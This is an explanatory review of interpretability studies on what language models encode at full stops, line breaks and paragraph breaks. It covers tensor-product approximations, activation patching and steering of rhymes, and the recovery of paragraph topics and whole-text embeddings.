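The full formula for the hidden state is

$$W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b,$$

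where $f_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th word and $r_i$ the vector for its role. The matrix $W$ turns the grid into a vector of the right length, mixing its entries further, and $b$ shifts the result. For sentences, McCoy and colleagues used filler and role vectors with 100 entries each. This makes a grid of 10,000 numbers, which $W$ reduces to between 1,600 and 5,376, depending on the language model.

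They call their method for fitting the formula DISCOVER. The researchers choose the roles, and training then finds the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the real hidden states. To check the fit, they give this approximation to a decoder trained only on real hidden states. If the decoder still produces the right sentence, the formula has captured whatever the decoder relies on. They claim only that a language model's vectors end up with this structure, not that the model computes tensor products.

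### Order fits better than grammar

Whether the formula fits depends on the choice of roles. The roles that worked best for full stops give a word's position from both ends, so "spy" in "the spy helped the poet" is second from the left and fourth from the right. For lists, the approximations with these roles decoded about as well as the real hidden states. Using the preceding word as the role worked much worse, even though it allows 301 roles instead of 12, so the good fit isn't just due to having more numbers to adjust.

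For simple sentences, the roles subject, verb and object gave a perfect fit. This doesn't establish whether the vector at the full stop encodes grammatical role or word position, because the subject of these sentences is always the second word. The varied sentences distinguish the two because the subject's position varies. In "After the sailor hired the photographer, the runner avoided the magician", for example, the subject of the main verb is the eighth word.

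Here, roles based on word order fitted substantially better than roles based on each word's grammatical relation to the main verb. This surprised McCoy and colleagues, since earlier research had found a lot of grammatical information in language models. They suspected that order fitted better because their decoders had to write the words in order, so they trained new ones to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead. The roles based on order still fitted better. A decoder can apparently recover the words first and then derive the grammar from them.

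They conclude that full stops mainly record the linear order of words, while other tokens may hold more of the grammar. Attention would probably produce such a record if it simply collected the earlier words, because its weights depend partly on how far away a word is. The vector at the full stop therefore seems closer to a transcript of the sentence than a summary. But these decoders only had to reproduce wording or grammar, so we can't tell from them whether the full stop also holds more condensed information, such as the truth or sentiment that other studies found at punctuation.

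Words seem to combine with their positions in a regular way. To test this, McCoy and colleagues kept certain nouns out of certain positions while fitting the formula, then applied it to texts with those combinations. If a model used an unrelated vector for each combination, such as "lion" in third position, the formula could not predict the new ones. With five new combinations in one text, guessing which word goes where would succeed once in 120 attempts. In the middle layers of Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2, the formula succeeded in 86% to 90% of cases. Those figures come from the texts used to tune the method, and accuracy was zero without a penalty that discourages unnecessary entries in the filler and role vectors.

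### An approximation that decodes better than the original

For the varied sentences, the decoders did better with the approximations than with the real hidden states they were trained on, often by a wide margin. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, accuracy was 96% with the approximations and 71% with the real hidden states.

McCoy and colleagues explain this by arguing that the real hidden states follow the formula only roughly. The decoder learns to rely on the part that follows the formula, and the approximation contains only that part.

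Suppose one entry of the hidden state averages 1 when the subject is "spy" and −1 when it is "poet", and the decoder writes "spy" if the entry is positive and "poet" if it is negative. In real hidden states the entry varies around these averages, so it is sometimes negative in a sentence about a spy, and the decoder writes "poet". A formula fitted by minimising squared error outputs the averages themselves, 1 and −1, so the decoder always gets the subject right when it reads the formula's output.

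This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't mean that the full stop holds enough to reproduce 96% of the sentences. The formula receives the words and their places as input, so it can put back a word that the real hidden state has lost. The 71% is a better guide to what the hidden state holds, and a stronger decoder might recover more. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a successful formula may contain information that the language model's vectors lack.

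The irregularities may also be useful to the model. The formula adds up the words one at a time, so it leaves out anything that depends on a particular combination of words, such as the meaning of an idiom. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these irregularities could help neural networks handle the parts of language that don't follow strict rules.

### Putting the approximation back into the model

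A newly trained decoder, like a probe, can show that the vector at the full stop contains the sentence's wording, but not that the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments in which GPT-OSS itself had to produce the answers.

They gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting a sentence in the passive, in the present tense or as a question. They then replaced the input's hidden states with approximations at every token and layer, except those of the fixed instructions and worked examples. With the best set of roles, the model stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task.

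These experiments also tested whether the hidden state at each token encodes only that token or earlier tokens too. For "The spy helped the poet", one version of the formula has the hidden state at "helped" contain only "helped", in the role of verb. Another version also includes "The" and "spy", with roles that reflect how each relates to the verb. The second version, with roles tailored to the task, worked best on all six tasks. GPT-OSS therefore seems to keep information about earlier tokens at each position.

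The winning version had the most roles in five of the six tasks, which may have given it an advantage. On syllogisms, however, it had fewer roles than the version based on linear order (1,772 against 1,956) and still beat it. On the three language tasks, it did only slightly better than the linear-order version.

The preference for grammar over order is the opposite of the result at full stops. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since rewriting a sentence in the passive requires the model to identify its subject and object. The formula also had to fit every token in these experiments, and only a small share of those tokens were full stops.

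### Editing one word at a time

Replacing everything at once shows that the approximations are good enough, but it doesn't show which parts GPT-OSS uses. For that, McCoy and colleagues edited individual words. The formula makes this a matter of addition and subtraction. To turn "cats chase dogs" into "cats chase birds" in the earlier example, with "birds" as (0, 2), one subtracts the grid for "dogs" as object and adds the one for "birds" as object:

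$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Unlike activation patching, editing a hidden state this way needs no second prompt to copy from. In 90.3% of tests, across 31 kinds of edit to its real hidden states, GPT-OSS answered as if the input had changed.

| Edit to the hidden states | Success rate |
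|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 98% |
| Change which Python function the program calls | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 96% |

For example, changing 3 to 8 in "−2 + 3 × −4" should change the answer from −14 to −34. Moving "polite" from "tourists" to "economists" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" should make GPT-OSS respond as though the economists were polite.

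An edit that moves an adjective might change only its position in the word order, so McCoy and colleagues compared edits that change the position in the same way but the grammatical role differently. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place attaches it to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it away from the object. If GPT-OSS relied only on word order, each edit would work equally well in the other sentence. In eight such comparisons, the edits succeeded 94% to 100% of the time in their own type of sentence and 0% to 61% of the time in the other. GPT-OSS therefore responds to grammatical structure, though word order may still have played a part in some comparisons.

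The most important result for full stops comes from comparing complete and local edits. A complete edit that replaces "spy" with "astronaut" changes the hidden state at "spy" and at every later token because, under the formula, each of these states contains a copy of the word. A local edit changes only the state at "spy". Local edits usually worked almost as well as complete edits for replacing a word, but they worked much worse for moving one.

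GPT-OSS seems to take a word's identity mainly from the word's own position, as with the numbers in arithmetic word problems, which would make the copy at the full stop largely redundant for these tasks. Information about structure is spread over more tokens. The full stop could be an important one, but the complete edits also changed many others. A complete edit that leaves the full stop unchanged would measure how much it contributes.

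### Context at "the"

If traces of earlier words reach every later token, full stops may not be special. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, compared tokens of all kinds. They combined one token's hidden states from every layer into a single vector and gave it to a trainable copy of the language model, which tried to reconstruct the text before that token. The score for token $i$ is

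$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the combined vector and $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens. A lower score means a better reconstruction. If the copy gives the true text a probability of 0.1, the score is 2.3, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

In all the OPT, Phi and Llama models that Razzhigaev and colleagues examined, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores on Wikipedia text, and nouns had among the highest. The researchers suggest that models may use punctuation and determiners to collect memory or overall meaning.

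The low scores for determiners are evidence against the idea that the full stop has a special role in storing a finished sentence, since "the" usually comes in the middle of one. The hidden state at "the" may instead be rich in context because the model is about to predict a noun and needs context to choose among the many that could follow. This could be true whether or not later tokens use that hidden state.

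The method can't distinguish between these explanations. It uses all layers together, including the last, which later tokens can't access. The copy also starts out as a complete language model, so it can fill gaps with likely text. The scores are useful for comparing tokens but, unlike the exact matches of McCoy and colleagues, don't show how much of the wording survives.

### Deleting text is a different test

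Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted minor words and punctuation from the input. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and on BABILong-4k, which hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of other text. In one version, they used GPT-4o to delete only the words and punctuation that it classified as unnecessary for the meaning.

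| Deleted from the input | Fall in MMLU accuracy (points) | Fall in BABILong-4k accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Articles ("a", "an", "the") | 0.6 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.4 |
| Common function words | 3.0 to 6.5 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| Whatever GPT-4o judged unnecessary | 1.6 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 |

The negative figure is a tiny gain for Llama-3-8B when articles were deleted. The study's abstract singles out commas as important, but the experiments deleted them only along with other tokens, so their separate effect is unknown.

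Razzhigaev and colleagues take the losses as further evidence that models store context at these tokens. But deleting a comma also removes a sign of where a clause ends, moves the words after it closer to those before it, and makes the text less like the model's training data. Any of these changes could lower accuracy even in a model that stores nothing at commas.

The opposite error is possible too. A model that normally stores a summary at the full stop might store it at the next token when the full stop is missing, and perform just as well. Editing the hidden state avoids both problems because the text stays the same and only the stored content changes.

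Results on BABILong-4k suggest that lost storage doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 32.2% when all function words and punctuation were deleted, but only 30.8% when GPT-4o was told to delete only what was safe to remove. If lost storage were the only cause, deleting more of these tokens should have lowered accuracy further.

### A full stop as a boundary

A full stop can also affect a model simply by marking where a sentence ends. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, measured how far back a model needs to look to predict the next word. They gave GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B 100-word passages in English and Chinese. They kept the last 1 to 20 words intact and removed the earlier ones, shuffled them or replaced them with random words. They compared each model's predictions with those it made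 from the original passage, using a measure that is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Predictions moved closer to the original as the intact part grew. They improved sharply when it reached back past the start of the current sentence and changed little after that. For example, if the sentence so far has ten words, going from eight intact words to twelve helps much more than going from twelve to sixteen. The effect was about as strong in larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 72 billion parameters, and with passages of 1,000 words. A GPT-2 with random weights didn't show it. People who continued Chinese texts under similar conditions showed a weaker effect.

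Liu and Ding then looked for the cue that caused the effect. The effect nearly disappeared when they deleted the last punctuation mark before the predicted word. It weakened but remained when they kept the punctuation and made the sentences meaningless by swapping in random nouns and verbs. Commas followed by "and", "or" or "but" had a clear effect in Chinese but little or none in English, perhaps because a Chinese comma more often separates complete sentences.

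This effect can occur without a summary at the full stop. When the intact part reaches back just past the start of the sentence, it includes the preceding full stop, but most of the text before that is missing or scrambled. The full stop can't hold an accurate summary of words that the model never saw in the right order. It can still indicate that a new sentence has begun, and the model may then give less weight to what came before. Losing this cue could also explain part of the damage that Razzhigaev and colleagues found when they deleted punctuation.

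*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) examined a language model's hidden states as it processed stories. At the end of a sentence, the hidden states varied in more independent directions and their path from token to token became straighter. A larger change followed as the next sentence began. Whether a word ended a sentence helped to explain these patterns even after He and colleagues accounted for how hard the word was to connect with the preceding text. It explained much less about how unlikely the next token was under the model. The increase in independent directions could reflect a full stop gathering information from many words, or the model preparing for a next sentence that could begin in many ways.

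## Rhymes and paragraph topics at line breaks

A boundary token could also hold information about text that the model has not yet written. Rhyming couplets are a convenient way to test this. After the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night", where the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break. The model could select "night", or at least its sound, at the line break and write the line to end that way. It could also write the line word by word and attend to "fright" only when it reaches the rhyme.

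Under a causal mask, any information about "night" at the line break must come from the preceding text, mainly from "fright". The same result can therefore look like a plan for the next line or a memory of the last one, and much of the difficulty is in distinguishing them.

### Decoding a rhyme eight tokens early

Ma and Rui had Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models complete 1,200 couplets that began with lines by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the completions to predict the second rhyme word from the hidden state at one position, and tested the probes on the other 200. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word much better than probes on the words after it, although those words are closer to the rhyme.

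The gap in accuracy between the line break and the next token tended to grow with model size. In Gemma-3, accuracy was higher at the line break by 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

As a control, Ma and Rui trained the same kind of probe on 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance to the predicted token. For a token eight places ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so a probe normally can't read a word from hidden states that far in advance.

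The first line of a couplet leaves only a few good candidates for the last word of the second, a constraint that ordinary text doesn't place on the eighth word ahead. A probe that recovers "fright" from the line break could therefore be relying on which words commonly complete the rhyme, such as "night" and "light", even if the model hasn't chosen one yet. This shortcut evidently works to some extent, because probes on the first rhyme word also did well. They peaked in early layers, where the hidden state mostly encodes the word's identity.

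### Changing the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B

To find out which models use the information at the line break, Ma and Rui patched it. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". Both prompts include the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the model writes the rest. They copied one hidden state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". One patched completion was "and hoped that someone would appear". A patch can't work just by changing the first word after the line break, because the prompt already supplies that word.

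The experiment used five pairs with 20 completions each, for 100 completions at each layer and position. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word was very effective in early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62, where patching the line break began to work. The line-break effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of completions took the new rhyme. The 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the rate varied from 40% to 90% across the five pairs.

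One would expect this pattern if the line break acts as a relay. Before layer 30, a change at the rhyme word can still reach the line break. Afterwards, the line break has its own copy of the rhyme, and later tokens get the rhyme mainly from there. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff.

They didn't find it in any of the other models. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they patched a position in all layers at once.

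| Model | Rhyme word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore seem to retrieve the rhyme from the rhyme word itself while generating the second line, although a probe can also find the rhyme at their line breaks. Differences in tokenization can't explain the result. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat the comma and the line break as one token and Gemma-3 treats them as two, but the smaller Gemma-3 models use the same tokens as the 27B model and show no handoff. Patching the comma in Gemma-3-27B did almost nothing, so the effect is specific to the line break.

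Five pairs make a small sample, but Ma and Rui reached the same conclusion with a second method and more data. They used steering, which adds a fixed vector to one hidden state, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) had done in *What's the plan?* To steer from rhymes in "-ick" to rhymes in "-ain", the vector is

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{ain}} - \bar h_{\text{ick}}),$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average hidden state at that position over many first lines with the same rhyme. If the averages are (4, 1) for "-ain" and (2, 3) for "-ick", the vector is (3, −3), and a hidden state of (2, 2) becomes (5, −1).

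In a test of ten rhyme sounds with 100 lines each, steering at the line break in Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases between layers 30 and 40. Steering at the line break had no measurable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. These results support the contrast between the models well, though the figure of 63% is imprecise.

### Five heads that work together

To trace how information about the rhyme reaches the line break, Ma and Rui ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. The top three had between 95% and 99% of their attention on that word.

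Ma and Rui then replaced these heads' outputs at the line break with those from the other run. Replacing any one head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three had almost none. Replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. The jump may occur because the remaining heads can still supply the original rhyme when only three carry the new one.

A stricter version of the experiment isolates the route from the rhyme word through the heads to the line break. In a first run, Ma and Rui changed only the state at the rhyme word and recorded the five heads' resulting outputs. In a second run, they left the prompt unchanged and inserted only those outputs. This changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, or 90% of the 63% they got by replacing the whole state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. The 90% is uncertain because it comes from the same five pairs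 and its interval extends past 100%.

The five heads in Gemma-3-27B carry rhyme information from the end of the first line to the line break. The experiment doesn't show whether that information already includes the word "appear" or only that the next line should rhyme with "fear".

### Two routes to the rhyme

Ma and Rui acknowledge that the state at the line break might influence the output only when a researcher inserts it. Maar and colleagues tested whether the model needs the line break, by blocking attention to it in Gemma3 27B. The model still rhymed well. It also rhymed well when they blocked attention to the last word of the first line instead, and failed only when they blocked both. (In the second case the line break itself must still have had access to the last word, or it could not have known the rhyme.)

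Neither the line break nor the rhyme word is strictly necessary. The patching results suggest that Gemma normally relies on the line break from the middle layers on, and the blocking results suggest that it can use the rhyme word instead. Backup heads in GPT-2 similarly compensate when the main heads are missing.

Maar and colleagues also compared 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using ten rhyme sounds and 1,000 completions for each condition. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Size alone can't explain this, because Gemma2 9B is smaller than Gemma-3-12B and far smaller than Llama-3.1-70B, in which Ma and Rui found almost no effect. Nobody seems to know yet what Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B share that the other models lack.

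In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads in layers 30 and 31 that attend from the second line to both the last word and the line break of the first. To test them, they steered the model at the line break, recorded the two heads' outputs, and inserted only those outputs into a run without steering. This recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they change the prediction mainly towards the end of the second line.

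Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same mechanism in small models and did not find it. In Gemma 2 2B, he replaced the entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in its last rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%, so any real effect must be very small. The two states differed, so the line break contains some trace of the rhyme word, but Gemma 2 2B doesn't use it for the rhyme.

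The state at the line break did affect the next word. Jacopin used a transcoder, a network that splits a model's activations into more interpretable features, to add the feature for "around" at the line break. Gemma 2 2B then began the next line with "around" in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes as the original poem required. An intervention at a boundary can thus strongly affect the text that follows without changing any plan for how that text ends.

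### A sound or a particular word

The first line already contains the rhyme sound, but usually not the word that will complete the rhyme. If the model represents "rabbit" at the line break, for instance, it has done more than store the first line.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent candidate rhymes at a line break, before it writes the next line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also added features for unrelated words such as "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

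This is better evidence of a plan than a change of rhyme sound, because the intervention targeted particular words and also changed the words leading up to them. However, as Jacopin notes, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, which they attribute either to gaps in their method or to the model not always planning. Maar and colleagues add that the study did not analyse the last word of the first line, so the rhyme could have been available there too. Lindsey and colleagues' features for planned words had an effect only at the line break, but other features might have had an effect elsewhere.

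Control over particular words is weaker in the Gemma models. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night" at the line break, after a first line ending in "tight". Since the two words rhyme, a vector for the sound alone can't favour either. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Even these changes might reflect the topic more than a chosen word, because they computed the vectors from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other. A vector that makes the poem a little darker would also favour "night".

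### Writing towards the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). They argue that predicting a future word from a hidden state isn't enough to establish planning, since a probe could easily predict the future output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no plan.

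For example, Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Features for "accountant" are active before the model produces the article, and setting them to zero makes "an" less likely. These features meet the second condition because they affect a word that comes before "accountant". By contrast, a model may already represent "Austin" after "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

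Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning in Qwen-3 models writing couplets. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. To test for backward planning, they checked whether the earlier words in the second line had changed to suit the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the steered and original lines and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for each, so the earlier words in the steered line did not suit it any better.

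Their circuit analysis suggests why. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line end cause Qwen3 to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. This agrees with Ma and Rui, who found that Qwen3 relies on the rhyme word rather than the line break.

Maar and colleagues nevertheless report backward planning in all 23 of their models, including Qwen3. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. The new word came from the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. For instance, given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model may well write "trick" without having seen that the first line ended in "brick".

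The two findings may be compatible, since a model can prepare for a rhyme in the last few words of a line. In the four Gemma2 9B couplets that Maar and colleagues analysed most closely, steering replaced the last two to five words, as when "every trick" became "sun and rain". Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in larger Qwen-3 models that set up short phrases such as "in the night". This kind of preparation requires the model to look a few words ahead, but not to choose the ending at the line break.

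### Moving a paragraph break into an empty prompt

To check a paragraph's topic, researchers have to judge whether two texts are about the same thing, since there is no rhyme to look for. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, asked Gemma-2-9B to write about one topic and then, in a new paragraph, about another. They saved the hidden states from every layer at the paragraph break between the two. They then gave the model a prompt containing only a start marker and a paragraph break, inserted the saved states at that break, and let it write.

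Without the inserted states, this prompt contains no information about the topic, so any resemblance to the original second paragraph beyond chance must come from the single position that they moved. They measured resemblance by using a separate model to turn each text into a vector, then taking the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the vectors. Over 1,000 texts on 20 pairs of topics, the distance was 0.973 for the empty prompt and 0.214 with the inserted states.

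Much of this improvement could come from the first word. The inserted states include the one after the last layer, from which the model decodes its next token, and a paragraph about astrophysics may well start with "Astrophysics". Pochinkov and colleagues therefore also gave the empty prompt the first one or two tokens of the real paragraph. The distance fell to 0.616 with one token and to 0.303 with two. The inserted states still reduced the distance more, but two ordinary tokens achieved most of the same reduction.

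A few dozen informal trials on more complex topics gave mixed results. Given the paragraph break before a text on alternative energy storage, the model wrote about alternative energy sources in general. Given the one before a text on recent findings in astrophysics, it wrote about recent advances in artificial intelligence, as if it had kept "recent" and "findings" but lost the subject.

### How much of the next paragraph is there

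*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to about ten million paragraphs that Llama-3.2-3B had written in response to varied prompts. It compared two ways of reading the state at a paragraph break. The first transfers the state into an empty prompt. The second uses a linear map trained on 100,000 paragraphs. The map's input is what the attention and MLP layers add at the break in the last 12 of the model's 28 layers, and its output is a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents the next paragraph. SONAR, a separate model that converts text to vectors and back, then turns the predicted vector into text.

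| Text compared with the real next paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Written from an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Written after moving the state into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| Written from the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Decoded with the linear map | 0.55 |
| Written again from all the preceding text | 0.82 |
| The real paragraph, converted to a vector and back | 0.94 |

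Both methods recover roughly as much information as the first five tokens provide, though the exact comparison depends on the similarity measure. With a different model for comparing texts, the linear map scored 0.51 and the transfer 0.33, against 0.44 for the first five tokens.

The linear map recovered a paragraph's topic more often than the transfer did, but its details less often. A language model judged that the linear map's text came at least from a field related to the real paragraph's in 76% of cases, compared with 43% for the transfer and 4% for the empty prompt. The transfer reproduced details with some supporting facts in 15% of cases and the linear map in 3%. Even when the model wrote the paragraph again from the full text, it did so in only 79% of cases.

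For a paragraph about a poetry conference in Toronto, the linear map produced a paragraph about a poetry conference in Cologne, while the transfer produced a generic conference report with placeholders for the year, place and field. For a paragraph about migraine triggers, the linear map produced text about migraine and the transfer produced text about sleep.

Pochinkov and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict an outline of the whole text from the last token of the prompt. The predicted outline matched the text's subject at least loosely in 61% of cases, but shared even basic details with the real outline in only 24%. For an article on *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about a metre tall, the predicted outline began with the discovery of "small-scale dinosaurs".

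### A plan, or the topic so far

*Parascopes* counts information about a coming paragraph as planning if a researcher can decode it before the model writes the paragraph. By this definition, the similarities of 0.43 and 0.55 are evidence of limited planning. Hanna and Ameisen include the earlier paragraph experiments among those that look for a goal without showing that the model reasons towards it.

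Much of the result could also have a simpler explanation. Consecutive paragraphs of an article usually have the same subject, so a state that records only what the text has been about would help to predict the next paragraph. The linear map could learn this from its 100,000 examples. It is good at subjects and poor at details, as expected if it relied mainly on the topic so far. None of the baselines in the table measures how similar the next paragraph is to the previous one, which would show how much of the result remains to be explained.

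Pochinkov and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on Gemma-2-9B by using unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture. They moved the states from each token around the paragraph break into an empty prompt and had the model write 64 continuations per token. Over 20 pairs of topics, the continuations' average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that Gemma-2-9B does fairly little planning ahead and forms its plan for a paragraph only when it reaches that paragraph.

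The jump is real, but part of it probably comes from the method. A state from the middle of a sentence about blockchain leads the model to finish that sentence, and would do so even if it also contained a plan to discuss Mayan architecture afterwards. Low similarity before the break is therefore weak evidence that the model has no plan yet.

The high similarity at the break has a different problem. A model would probably not go from blockchain to Mayan architecture unless its instructions named both topics. Attention could therefore be copying the second topic from the instructions to the break when the first paragraph ends, much as it brings "fright" to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Such a copy would be more than a guess from the preceding text, which was about blockchain, but it wouldn't require the model to have decided anything about the new paragraph beyond its subject.

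Another test supports the idea that the break itself prompts this retrieval. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced a token near the end of the first paragraph with a paragraph break and transferred the state from that position. With the inserted break five tokens before the real one, the similarity to the second topic was 0.45, compared with 0.62 at the real break. The effect varied a lot between tokens, and they caution that it does not occur in general.

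They also checked whether the next word explains the result. They prompted the model for a paragraph on cleaning the house followed by one on either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks, then combined the early layers of one prompt's state with the late layers of the other's. Layers 25 to 35 of 42 had the most influence on what the model wrote. The last layer added a distinct jump of about 0.1 in similarity, which they attribute to its direct effect on the first word. Most of the topic information therefore enters before the layer that reveals the next word, unlike in Jacopin's experiment, where the state at the line break affected little besides the next word.

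Even so, an empty prompt leaves the model no other source for its topic. In the original text, later tokens can attend directly to the words "monster trucks" in the instructions, and might not use the paragraph break at all. For a closer parallel to the rhyme experiments, a researcher could copy the state at the paragraph break from the kidney disease prompt into the monster truck prompt and leave the instructions in place. If the model then wrote about kidney disease, it would be taking its topic from the break, as Gemma-3-27B takes its rhyme from the end of the line.

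## One vector for a whole text

The hidden state at a paragraph break can carry a topic into an empty prompt, but few details. Many applications need a single vector to hold more than that. Search systems often store one vector per document, and researchers sometimes use one to describe a model's state after it has written a long answer. The last position seems the natural source for this vector in a model with a causal mask, because only the last position can attend to the whole text. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states at all positions.

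### Averaging over generated text

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared the two options on text that a model writes itself. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia, each after the words "Imagine what it would look like to see", and let the model write 128 tokens. If $h_t$ is the last layer's hidden state at the $t$-th generated token, the two candidates are

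$$\bar h_{\text{last}} = h_{128}, \qquad \bar h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t=1}^{128} h_t.$$

To see which vector better reflects the scene in the caption, they used DINOv2, a vision model, to compute a vector for each caption's image. The two vectors come from different models, so comparing them entry by entry would be meaningless. Wang and colleagues instead compared similarities. They took the dot product $K_{ij}$ of the vectors for captions $i$ and $j$ and the dot product $L_{ij}$ for the two images, and shifted both tables so that every row averages zero. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ as the shifted tables, the score is

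$$\frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} \tilde K_{ij}^2 \; \sum_{i \neq j} \tilde L_{ij}^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the models agree completely about which scenes are alike, and unrelated vectors score about 0. Suppose four captions describe a lighthouse by day, a lighthouse at night, a horse by day and a horse at night. The language model groups them by subject, so pairs with the same subject have a shifted similarity of 0.4 and all other pairs have −0.2. The score is 1 if the vision model also groups the scenes by subject, and −0.5 if it groups them by time of day.

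| Vector | Agreement with the images |
|---|---|
| Average over the generated text | 0.411 |
| Largest value of each entry over the generated text | 0.351 |
| Average weighted by attention | 0.293 |
| Best single position in the generated text | 0.291 |
| Average over the prompt | 0.184 |

The average did better than the best single position, even though the researchers used the images' vectors to choose that position, which gave it an advantage. They also measured how many of a caption's ten nearest neighbours were the same for its image. The overlap was 12.1% for the average over the generated text, 7.8% for the average over the caption, 6.2% for the caption's last token and 2.9% for the last generated token, compared with about 1% by chance.

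The last generated token gave a poor result, but that token is only where the 128-token limit cut off the text. For a caption about the Poolbeg power station, for example, the text stops after "Now", the first word of a new paragraph. The state there may differ a lot from the state at the end of a finished answer.

Some of the advantage over the prompt probably comes from knowledge the model adds as it writes. Qwen3 recalled that Poolbeg is in Dublin, which the caption doesn't mention, while OLMo3-7B wrongly placed it near Toronto. When Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 on OLMo3's texts, averaging over more tokens first improved the agreement and then reduced it. They suspect errors like this one caused the decline.

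### What mixtures of segments show

To locate the information, Wang and colleagues averaged the first, middle and last thirds of each text separately. They then combined the three averages using 210 different sets of weights. Mixtures consistently agreed with the images better than any third alone did, and the same was true when they divided the text into smaller segments.

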